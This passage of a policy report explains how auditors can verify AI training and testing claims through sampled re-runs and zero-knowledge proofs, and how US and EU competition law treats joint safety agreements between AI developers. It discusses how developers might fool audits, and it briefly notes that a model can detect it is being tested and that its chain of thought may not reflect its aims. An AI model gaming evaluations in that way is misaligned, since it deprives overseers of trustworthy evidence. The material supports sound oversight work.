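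### Re-running parts of a training run

A developer may also claim that it trained a model on certain data and left out other data, such as instructions for making weapons. An auditor could not check this by repeating the whole run and comparing the finished models because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different weights. Short stretches of training are easier to check, since an auditor who has the same starting weights and the same data in the same order should get nearly the same result.

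The developer divides the training run into segments, saves the model's state at the start and end of each one, and deposits hashes of these states, the data and the code. The auditor picks segments at random only after this deposit, because a developer that knew the sample in advance would need to be honest only about those segments. The auditor then re-runs the chosen segments and compares the results with the saved states.

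The arithmetic is the same as for a run of failed attacks in a bounty. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor picks *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the segments are false and the auditor re-runs 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the chance is about 6 per cent, and the auditor would have to re-run roughly 3,000 segments to raise it to 95 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a developer that misreports much of a run, but a poor way to detect a short burst of training on forbidden data.

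The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. GPUs round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounding, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, which could hide a small deception. If a re-run exposes a false segment only half the time, the 95 per cent in the first example drops to about 78 per cent. Developers can force their GPUs to repeat calculations exactly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight GPUs.

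In an early version of this approach, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally store snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's records of its large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits such a check into two conditions: re-running the declared work must give the declared result, and it must be impractical to produce records that pass without doing the work. A developer could meet the first condition and fail the second by joining segments from different runs, since each segment would pass on its own. To prevent this, auditors need low-compute tests on every segment as well as compute-intensive re-runs of a few.

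Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe software that takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed log, and replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. Each false update has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, so if a run contained 300 false updates, the replays would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. With ten false updates, that falls to about 10 per cent, however long the run. In experiments, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

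These are among the most practical results so far, but they depend on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour. A company with billions of dollars at stake might be able to, though a student seeking a place on a research leaderboard probably couldn't. Their paper also allows a stronger but slower form of proof in place of the program.

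As with fines for haste, a larger penalty can make up for a small chance of detection. If the chance is 6 per cent, the penalty has to be about 17 times the gain from cheating. Imposing such a penalty is harder when a mismatch could also come from a faulty chip or a software bug. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

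### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used, such as a model's weights. The checker relies on mathematics and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights. The company then writes the model's computation as a very long list of equations connecting the weights, the input, every intermediate value and the output. The checker sends random challenges, and the company's answers will be consistent only if the hidden values satisfy the equations.

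A few challenges are enough because these proofs encode the values as polynomials, and different polynomials agree at a limited number of points. Two polynomials of degree three, for example, can agree at no more than three points. If the checker picks a point at random from roughly 10⁷⁷ possibilities, there is almost no chance that it will be one of the three where a company's false polynomial matches the true one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique that uses such challenges to halve a long sum repeatedly, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

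Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. Xia and colleagues compiled the figures below from several research groups, whose hardware and methods differed, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| What the proof covers | Model size | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A model reading 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
| A model writing text | 124 million parameters | One minute for up to 174 tokens |
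| One step of low-cost fine-tuning, which adjusts a small part of a finished model | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |

The fine-tuning proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per proof, proving a million steps would take one GPU more than seven years. Models near the frontier are also much larger than those in the table. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has about a trillion. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to have proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second. This would be a remarkable advance, but the only source is the company's blog.

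Researchers have found faster methods by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an established system that took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. Its own method took milliseconds, because the company commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the model. The proof was much larger, about 3.4 megabytes, and it revealed some of the weights.

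In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well a finished model does on a test, without covering the training process. The auditor first fixes the scoring rule, and the developer commits to the model's weights. Only then does the auditor choose the questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to them. Producing a proof would take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data to get these estimates, so a complete proof of a real test could take longer.

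For whole training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining network taps, hashes of intermediate results and zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. Earlier analysts estimated that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new design avoids most of that cost because it proves only a sample of the steps, but nobody has built it. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and frontier developers increasingly depend on both.

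Companies can't yet buy zero-knowledge proofs for a frontier model. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four vendors and found that none offered such proofs of a model's output. It concluded that the method still needed research and development.

Faster computers won't remove another limit, which is that some checks depend on facts outside the model's calculations. Whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, for example, may depend on an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method can cover every check of this kind. In one of its examples, a drug company wants to prove to a partner that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. To have the laboratory repeat the test, the partner would have to submit the molecule, and so would learn the secret. The solution is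 for the laboratory to sign its results, which the company can then use in a proof. The partner has to trust the laboratory, as the public has to trust an auditor.

### Undeclared runs and the wrong test

Technical proofs apply to what the company declares. A developer could keep a perfect log of one training run, prove that the run used only permitted data, and train another, undeclared model in a different building. The two highest audit levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to rule this out, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to start trying out the methods those levels would need.

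Compute accounting is meant to reveal hidden training runs by comparing the computing power a developer has with the work it declares. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked at least one developer to measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, official rules, including the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for models that may pose systemic risk, still depend on developers' own figures. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a discrepancy of just over a quarter in the accounts for that run could hide another model at the threshold. Cankaya argues that totals are too coarse and wants a record of each piece of work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence from a known group of computers, but does not cover undeclared ones. *Verifiable constraints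 on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead proposes checking that the work in a data centre has a structure that is natural for serving a model but impossible for training a frontier one. An inspector would still need to know where all the company's chips were.

Even a complete and accurate record may measure the wrong thing. A chip can attest that a model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in an agreed test, even if the test left out the most dangerous subject or the model detected that it was being tested. Liang and colleagues warn that their proofs cover one stated property and do not guarantee a model's overall safety. Cryptography can prevent a company from lying about its score, but people still have to decide whether the score is relevant.

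Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output, might reveal dangers that a test score misses. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended research into it specifically to support auditing and risk assessment. Auditors have had few chances to use it because developers have rarely shown them a model's internals. They have more often used chains of thought, as METR did at OpenAI. A chain of thought is good evidence only if it accurately reflects the model's aims and the model can't do the task without it. Cankaya suggests that states could require developers to maintain both conditions. For now, interpretability is more useful for giving auditors leads than for supporting a claim that a model is safe. An attestation could prove that someone ran an agreed interpretability tool on the right model, but not that the tool's reading was correct.

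### What rivals no longer need to share

Suppose developers A and B have promised each other to test new models for cyberattack skills before releasing them. B could prove that it kept the promise by sending A its test report, but A would then learn what B's next model can do. With an attested test, A would learn only that a model with a certain hash had passed. This protects B's secrets and lowers the legal risk, because competition law limits how much commercially sensitive information rivals may exchange.

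Software can also keep information more private than a human inspector, who would remember what they saw. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated such privacy-preserving checks, according to Lawfare. The parties can read the checking code in advance and confirm that it releases only the agreed answer. Two competing developers could use the same approach.

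Rivals can learn from even small disclosures. An exact score reveals more than a pass does, and a new entry in a public log, even if it is only a hash, may suggest that a model is nearly ready for release. Companies could avoid this by sending their proofs to an independent body that publishes all developers' passes together on fixed dates. That body, or an auditor, should also investigate any failed check, because finding out whether the cause was cheating or a faulty chip requires opening the records that the proof was meant to keep from rivals.

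## US antitrust law and the safety defence

An independent body can collect test results from rival developers only if those developers agree to take part, and American judges treat agreements between rivals with suspicion. Most of the law on the subject comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, because a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business. Every contract restrains somebody. A baker who promises Monday's bread to one café, for example, can't sell the same loaves to another. For more than a century, the Court has been working out which restraints are unreasonable.

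### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 covers only joint conduct, so a developer does not violate it by deciding on its own to delay a model, even if it hopes that its rivals will do the same.

Firms can make an agreement without signing anything or speaking to each other. Courts look for a shared commitment to a common plan, which they often infer from circumstances. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same minimum ticket price on cheaper cinemas. There was no proof that the distributors had discussed it among themselves, but the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

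Similar behaviour alone is not enough to show a conspiracy. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the US Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, since each had its own reasons for staying out. If four AI developers each delay a model after the same hacking incident, a court can't infer a conspiracy from the delays alone, but it might if the developers had first told one another how long they meant to wait.

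OpenAI's charter comes close to this line by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that nears human-level AI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the charter provides for "case-by-case agreements" on the details. Felstead also sees reason to doubt that OpenAI will act on the clause, because its conditions are so loosely defined.

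The rules of a trade or professional body can also count as an agreement, because its members have committed to following them. The leading case on safety, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978), concerned a code of ethics.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an antitrust problem for developers who want a commitment that outsiders can check. Notice to rivals, outside verification and penalties for cheating all make a joint promise credible, but they also give a plaintiff evidence that the firms made an agreement and a record of its terms.

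### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Some agreements between rivals are illegal per se, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the firms made them. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Defendants cannot defend themselves by arguing that their price was fair or that they were too small to affect the market. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court defended this rule partly on practical grounds, because without it every price-fixing trial would need a long economic inquiry into the industry. Speed limits similarly spare courts from having to decide whether a fast driver was driving safely.

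Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in Ohio v. American Express (2018), a case about contracts that stopped shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. The burden of proof shifts between the plaintiff and the defendant. Suppose several AI developers agree not to release any model until an outside laboratory has run a common cyberattack test on it, and a customer sues.

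1. The customer has to prove that the agreement substantially harmed competition. Higher prices, lower output or worse products would be direct evidence. Otherwise the customer can show that the developers have market power and that the agreement is likely to harm competition.
2. If the customer succeeds, the developers have to show a benefit to competition. They might prove that buyers can now compare models on a risk that was previously invisible to them.
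3. The customer can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. For example, the laboratory could publish its results without anyone having to hold back a release.

If the customer fails at the last step, many courts then weigh the harm against the benefit, but few cases get that far. In NCAA v. Alston (2021), the Supreme Court cited a count in which about 90 per cent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 had ended because the plaintiff could not prove substantial harm to competition. The plaintiffs in American Express lost at that point. They had shown that shops paid higher fees, but the Court required evidence about the card market as a whole, including cardholders.

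A defendant is therefore very likely to win under the rule of reason and very unlikely to win under the per se rule. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the choice between them "outcome-determinative" for agreements on the pace of AI development. Under an intermediate approach called a quick look, a court may skip the detailed market study and go straight to the defendants' justification if the agreement is plainly likely to harm customers.

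### Joint projects, shared information and boycotts

Courts are more lenient towards ancillary restraints, which are restrictions reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity. The idea goes back to an English case of 1711, which the U.S. Supreme Court retold in its 1978 opinion. A man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer in that area for a limited time. The judges upheld the promise because, although it deprived the neighbourhood of a possible second baker, few people would have paid much for the business without it.

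A modern example is Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare (2021). Two agencies that supplied travelling nurses worked together to fill hospital vacancies, and one promised not to poach the other's staff. A promise between rivals not to recruit from each other can be a crime when it stands alone. The federal appeals court that covers California judged this one under the rule of reason, because the agencies could not easily have worked together if one was using the arrangement to lure away the other's employees.

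Exchanging information can violate Section 1 even if the firms never agree on what to do with it. In United States v. Container Corporation (1969), cardboard box makers that accounted for about 90 per cent of shipments from plants in the south-eastern states told each other, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a customer, without promising to match it. The Supreme Court found a violation because there were few large sellers of nearly identical boxes and the exchange kept prices from falling. In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), the Court made clear that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can make a market work better.

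The antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on what the firms exchange and how many of them there are. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical facts about a threat, such as the signature of an attack and the defence against it, from competitively sensitive information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategy. Sharing sensitive information is especially risky in frontier AI because the market has only a handful of leading firms. The same document can also contain both kinds of information. For example, an engineer who warns a rival about a jailbreak may reveal that a new model is in its last week of testing.

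A group boycott, or collective refusal to deal, is an agreement between rivals not to trade with someone. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused its heater a seal of approval, and that member companies would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The association said it tested for safety. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because the manufacturer had alleged a conspiracy to keep its product off the market. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), the Court limited the per se rule for boycotts, broadly to groups that have market power or control something competitors need. If the leading AI developers and cloud companies agreed not to rent computers to any firm without the group's safety certificate, they could easily meet that description.

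### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under the Sherman Act. A convicted company can be fined up to $100 million, and a convicted individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for clear cases such as price fixing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings civil cases under its own statute, which forbids unfair methods of competition and covers anything that violates Section 1. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under state antitrust law. As Felstead notes, they don't have to follow a federal decision to leave an agreement alone.

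Private parties can sue if an illegal agreement has injured their business or property. If they win, they receive three times their actual loss (treble damages) plus lawyers' fees. Suppose an agreement costs five million subscribers $20 each. The loss is $100 million, so the defendants owe $300 million before fees. Each defendant is liable for the whole amount, and one that pays it has no right under federal law to make the others contribute. A small developer that joins an agreement among large developers could therefore owe far more than an amount proportional to its market share.

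On 18 September 2026, four subscribers filed a proposed antitrust class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for northern California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says they claim that an agreement to slow development makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began in July, when the leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

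The plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow for safety, but they object to private companies arranging the slowdown among themselves. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, rather than just voicing similar opinions, and that the agreement cost subscribers money.

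Even an antitrust investigation that finds no violation is expensive. According to the French technology site Clubic, a federal inquiry into coordinated slowing of AI development could involve several years' work, millions of pages of documents, testimony from chief executives, and the preservation of devices belonging to hundreds of employees. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise against a joint safety project that a court would probably find lawful.

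### The argument that safety is no defence

In an appendix to their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues warned that cooperation between AI companies could raise antitrust issues even when its purpose was beneficial, and that courts had consistently rejected defences based on safety or other public policy. Laid out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rival developers agree on how they will act.
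2. Their agreement limits how much they supply, or how good it is.
3. Courts refuse to consider the defence that competition itself is unsafe.
4. The agreement is therefore illegal, however much danger it averts.

The refusal comes from the engineers' case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants who designed bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The client could then negotiate a fee and, if the talks failed, start again with another engineer. When the government sued, the society replied that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners on design, and that awarding work to the lowest bidder would endanger the public.

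The engineers' argument is respectable and closely resembles the one AI developers make about racing. The engineers lost, although the trial judge made no finding on whether price competition had ever led to a dangerous structure. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that he did not need to. Congress had decided in 1890 that competition was good for the public, and the Court called a defence that it was bad for the public in one industry "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court also declined to make an exception for dangerous work, noting that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people too.

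In Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to dental insurers, and they defended the agreement as protecting patients' health. The insurers wanted the X-rays to check whether a treatment was necessary before paying for it. The dentists said that an insurer who looked only at an X-ray might refuse to pay for care the patient needed. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, but it upheld the FTC's order against the dentists without requiring a detailed study of the market. It rejected the health argument for the same reason it had rejected the engineers' safety argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), because the dentists were in effect claiming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. It also noted that the dentists had little evidence of any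 such harm.

The 1990 case had the most sympathetic defendants of the three. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended people who could not afford a lawyer, at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983, roughly 90 per cent of them stopped taking new cases until the city raised the rates. Within ten days officials feared that the criminal courts would collapse, and the city agreed to pay $35 an hour. An administrative judge saw no harm done and wanted to dismiss the FTC's complaint, since better pay would attract more lawyers and give poor defendants better representation.

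The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the old fees had been unreasonably low and that the boycott had improved the quality of legal defence. It still held the boycott illegal per se, because the lawyers had jointly withheld their services to raise their price and it was not the Court's task to judge whether a price-fixing agreement was socially useful.

They also argued, unsuccessfully, that the boycott was a form of political protest. Rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, but they may not restrain trade themselves to get it. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress to order a pause. Their legal position would be much weaker if they jointly stopped releasing models until Congress acted.

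The lawyers had compared themselves to black citizens in Mississippi who boycotted white merchants in a campaign for civil rights, which the Court had protected in 1982. The justices rejected the comparison because those citizens sought no commercial advantage, while the lawyers wanted more money. AI companies could argue that they would lose sales by slowing down. But a joint slowdown would also save each of them some of the spending needed to compete and preserve the current leaders' advantage, so a court would have reason to doubt that they were making a sacrifice.

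The Supreme Court has not changed its position since. In NCAA v. Alston (2021), which concerned limits on education-related benefits for student athletes, the justices unanimously rejected a request for lenient antitrust treatment based on the social value of college sport. They cited both National Society of Professional Engineers and Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association.

### Safety as something customers want

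These cases establish less than Brundage and colleagues' word "consistently" suggests. In each, the defendants withheld something from their customers, whether prices, X-rays or legal services. A joint safety project may instead give customers more information. If several developers pay an outsider to run the same test and publish the scores, buyers can choose the safer model, and each developer has a new reason to improve. The developers can defend such a project without arguing that competition is dangerous.

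The U.S. Supreme Court left room for agreements of this kind in the engineers' case. It listed safety, along with quality, service and durability, among the things that competition improves. It also accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, and said the society could return to the trial court if it wanted a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, wanted to leave more room. He wrote separately that the Court did not need to decide whether benefits other than increased competition could ever justify a profession's rules. His view did not win a majority, and after Alston it looks like a poor basis for a defence.

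California Dental Association v. FTC (1999) gives firmer support. The association restricted how its members could advertise discounts and the quality of their work. It argued that patients find dental services hard to judge and that the rules protected them from misleading claims. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this argument was plausible enough to require more than a quick-look analysis, and the association eventually won under the full rule of reason. Buyers of AI also find it hard to judge what they are getting, as Askell and colleagues argued in 2019. A common rule on how developers may describe their safety results would be fairly close to the dentists' advertising rules.

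Lower courts have also tolerated safety and quality standards when customers remain free to ignore them. In Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute (1988), a manufacturer of rods for oil wells complained that an industry body had taken too long to certify its new product. The appeals court ruled for the industry body, which had not stopped anyone from buying uncertified rods. The gas heater case had a different outcome because the members allegedly cut off the supply of gas. A certificate is therefore much easier to defend when the companies behind it have not also agreed to shut out anyone who lacks it.

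This reply to the safety argument has the most support in decided cases. It covers agreements that inform customers or make a product more attractive to them, but not obviously an agreement to withhold a product that customers want, even for their protection.

### Restraints needed for joint safety work

Developers could instead argue that a limit on output is ancillary to a safety project. Suppose two companies agree to test each other's unreleased models for three weeks, and each promises not to launch its model until the tests end, which delays both products slightly. Without that promise, either company could launch halfway through. Its partner would then be testing a product already on sale, and the public would already be exposed to any dangerous flaw. A court could reasonably find the delay necessary to the testing and judge the whole arrangement under the rule of reason.

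The reply is less convincing for larger restraints. If the two companies promised to release nothing for a year while safety research caught up, but did no research together, the promise would serve no joint project. If they did a little joint research, a court would ask why that research needed a year's delay. Aya and earlier cases solidly support the doctrine in general, but no American court appears to have applied it to rival AI companies or to a delay of this kind.

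Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that rivals who work together can create new products, share useful know-how and save money by operating on a larger scale. A court would weigh these benefits against any harm. Brundage and colleagues listed slower progress among several possible harms, but by 2026 some developers were proposing it as the purpose of an agreement.

### Preventing a catastrophe as extra output

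According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. On this view, an industry that causes a disaster will sell much less afterwards, so customers get more overall if a short delay prevents the disaster.

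The logic is easy to write down. Let *L* be the output lost through the delay, *D* the output that a disaster would destroy, and *r* the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of the disaster. The agreement raises expected output if

*r* × *D* > *L*

If a delay would reduce output by 10 units and a disaster would reduce it by 500 (both figures are invented), the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction with anything like the precision this requires. A court that accepted a developer's own estimate would have no obvious way to reject the next one. Under the per se rule, the court would not consider the estimate at all.

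In pleadings that the U.S. Supreme Court reprinted, the engineers' society also claimed that low bids save a little on design but lead to structures that cost more overall, because an efficient design takes more work. In effect, it argued that less competition would give clients more for their money. The Court did not ask whether this was true.

Lawrence's argument has one advantage over the engineers'. A client who hires a cheap engineer can learn from the mistake, and other clients can look at the result before choosing. A large enough AI disaster might leave no functioning market in which to learn. Many of the victims might never have bought the product, so their losses would not affect its price. But relying on harm to people who are not customers creates a legal difficulty, because courts usually weigh harms and benefits to customers in the market that the agreement restrains. In a merger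 case, United States v. Philadelphia National Bank (1963), the Supreme Court refused to let benefits in one market excuse harm to competition in another. It noted the question in Alston but did not settle it.

Lawrence's reply is therefore economically plausible but legally untested. It would help most if a court had already agreed to apply the rule of reason, but it gives the court little reason to do so. His ancillary restraints argument also requires a joint project beyond the delay itself, such as shared testing or repair of a known flaw.

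### Agreements on quality

Treating safety as part of quality also creates a risk for developers. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the antitrust division, warns in Clubic of quality fixing, in which rivals agree not to improve their products. His example is an agreement not to deploy safety measures. If three developers agreed not to add an expensive filter, they would suppress competition on safety just as a cartel suppresses competition on price.

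In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing since the 1950s to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as joint work on a public health problem, with free exchange of patents. They settled without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. The case is still a useful warning that companies can use a joint programme to slow down together while claiming to cooperate for the public good.

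Alford's point leaves room for companies to agree on a minimum level of safety, provided that each can exceed it and advertise the fact. Rules that set both a minimum and a maximum are much harder to defend. The point also applies to a model's abilities, which are part of its quality too. A customer who wants a model that writes better software would see an agreement to hold it back as an agreement not to improve the product. To defend such an agreement on the ground that safety is also part of quality, developers would have to persuade a court that customers were better off with the safer, less capable model, and explain why customers could not make that choice themselves.

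### Calling it a slowdown

John Bergmayer, legal director at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers have made their position worse by the way they describe their cooperation. According to Clubic, he told reporters that competition economists ask whether an agreement reduces output before they consider its stated purpose. The companies could have announced that they were developing safety procedures together. Slower releases would then have been a consequence of that work, and the companies could have based their case on the procedures.

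Holland & Knight make a similar distinction between a promise to slow development collectively and a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally because each company can still launch whenever it likes. Companies that secretly kept a shared timetable would gain little by publicly describing their agreement as joint research. In Timken Roller Bearing v. United States (1951), the Supreme Court refused to let firms justify an agreement to divide up markets by calling it a joint venture.

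The cases therefore offer good support for Bergmayer's advice if companies follow it by changing what they agree to do, but almost none if they change only the wording. Several chief executives have publicly called for a slower pace, and a plaintiff would quote them to show the purpose of any later agreement, however it was worded.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who took no part in any sale. In the engineers' case, however, the U.S. Supreme Court had already considered the claim that competition is harmful in some industries because of their special features. It said that such claims should go to Congress, which can exempt an industry from the Act, and that a court applying the rule of reason may not grant an exemption.

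## EU and UK competition law

Agreements between American AI developers also have to comply with European law if they affect customers in Europe. The main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that the article applies to foreign companies whose agreement has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. Leading AI developers sell worldwide, so most significant agreements between them would probably be covered.

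The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Article 101. It can order a company to end an infringement and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. An agreement that breaches the article is void, and anyone it harmed can sue in a national court, although EU law has no equivalent of American treble damages.

### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101(1) forbids agreements between companies that may affect trade between EU countries and have restricting competition as their "object or effect". As in the United States, an agreement doesn't have to be written down. Article 101 also covers a "concerted practice", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing, even if they never conclude an agreement. The article doesn't cover a company that acts alone.

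Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning they are harmful enough by nature that the Commission doesn't have to prove their effects. Price fixing and limits on output are the usual examples. For any other agreement, the Commission has to show a restriction "by effect", meaning actual or likely harm to price, output, quality, variety or innovation that is large enough to matter.

An agreement can restrict competition by object even if its aim is worthy. In Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society (2008), Irish beef processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying the others to leave. The processors said they were rescuing an industry in crisis. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the plan still restricted competition by object.

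AI developers that agreed to train fewer models would have to distinguish their agreement from that one. The courts interpret restriction by object strictly and often rely on past experience of similar agreements, so the developers could argue that enforcers have no experience of pacts to prevent a catastrophe. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) also allow the Commission to infer harm from an agreement's terms, aims and context, even if it has never judged a similar one.

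### The four conditions for exemption

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions in Article 101(3). These conditions would apply if several developers restricted competition by agreeing not to release any model until an outside laboratory had tested it for cyberattack capabilities.

1. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The developers would need evidence that the joint delay makes their models safer, and by roughly how much.
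2. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Customers who wait longer for a model have to be at least as well off overall.
3. Each restriction must be indispensable. If the laboratory could do the same work without a joint delay, the delay fails this condition.
4. The agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Safety can count as a benefit under the first condition. In a 1994 decision on a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain, the Commission accepted that a new type of car glass would contribute to drivers' safety. The companies were working together to bring a better product to market sooner. Developers that delay a product would find the benefit harder to prove.

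These conditions resemble the American rule of reason but put more of the burden of proof on the companies, which have to prove all four once the Commission has established a restriction. EU law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule. A company can ask for an exemption even for a restriction by object, though Hua and Belfield expect such requests to succeed very rarely.

### Public-interest aims

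The US Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. In Wouters (2002), the Court of Justice was more receptive to a similar argument from the Dutch bar, which had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the rule restricted competition but held that it did not breach Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In Meca-Medina (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules.

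Under Wouters, a European court can accept a public-interest aim that has nothing to do with improving competition, which is the clearest difference from American law. But Hua and Belfield point out that the rule at issue in Wouters had a public-law character, since Dutch law gave the bar the task of regulating lawyers. A group of AI developers has no such mandate. In European Superleague Company (2023), the Court ruled that the Wouters exception cannot justify a restriction by object. The exception might therefore help a standards body defend a safety rule, but it would be little use to companies that had agreed to limit output.

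Article 101 doesn't apply if a law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, but it does apply if officials merely encourage the conduct. After the mad cow crisis of 2000 and 2001, federations of French farmers and slaughterhouses agreed on minimum prices for beef and limits on imports, with the agriculture minister's encouragement. The Commission fined them, and in 2006 the EU's lower court upheld the finding but reduced the fines. By the same reasoning, signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI doesn't protect developers that also agree with each other to do only what is in the code.

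### The riskiest forms of AI cooperation

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies, including bounties, shared benchmarks and a promise to give away extreme profits. They concluded that companies could make most of them lawful with fairly simple precautions. The article relies on 2011 guidelines that the Commission replaced in 2023, so its details on standards and information exchange are partly out of date.

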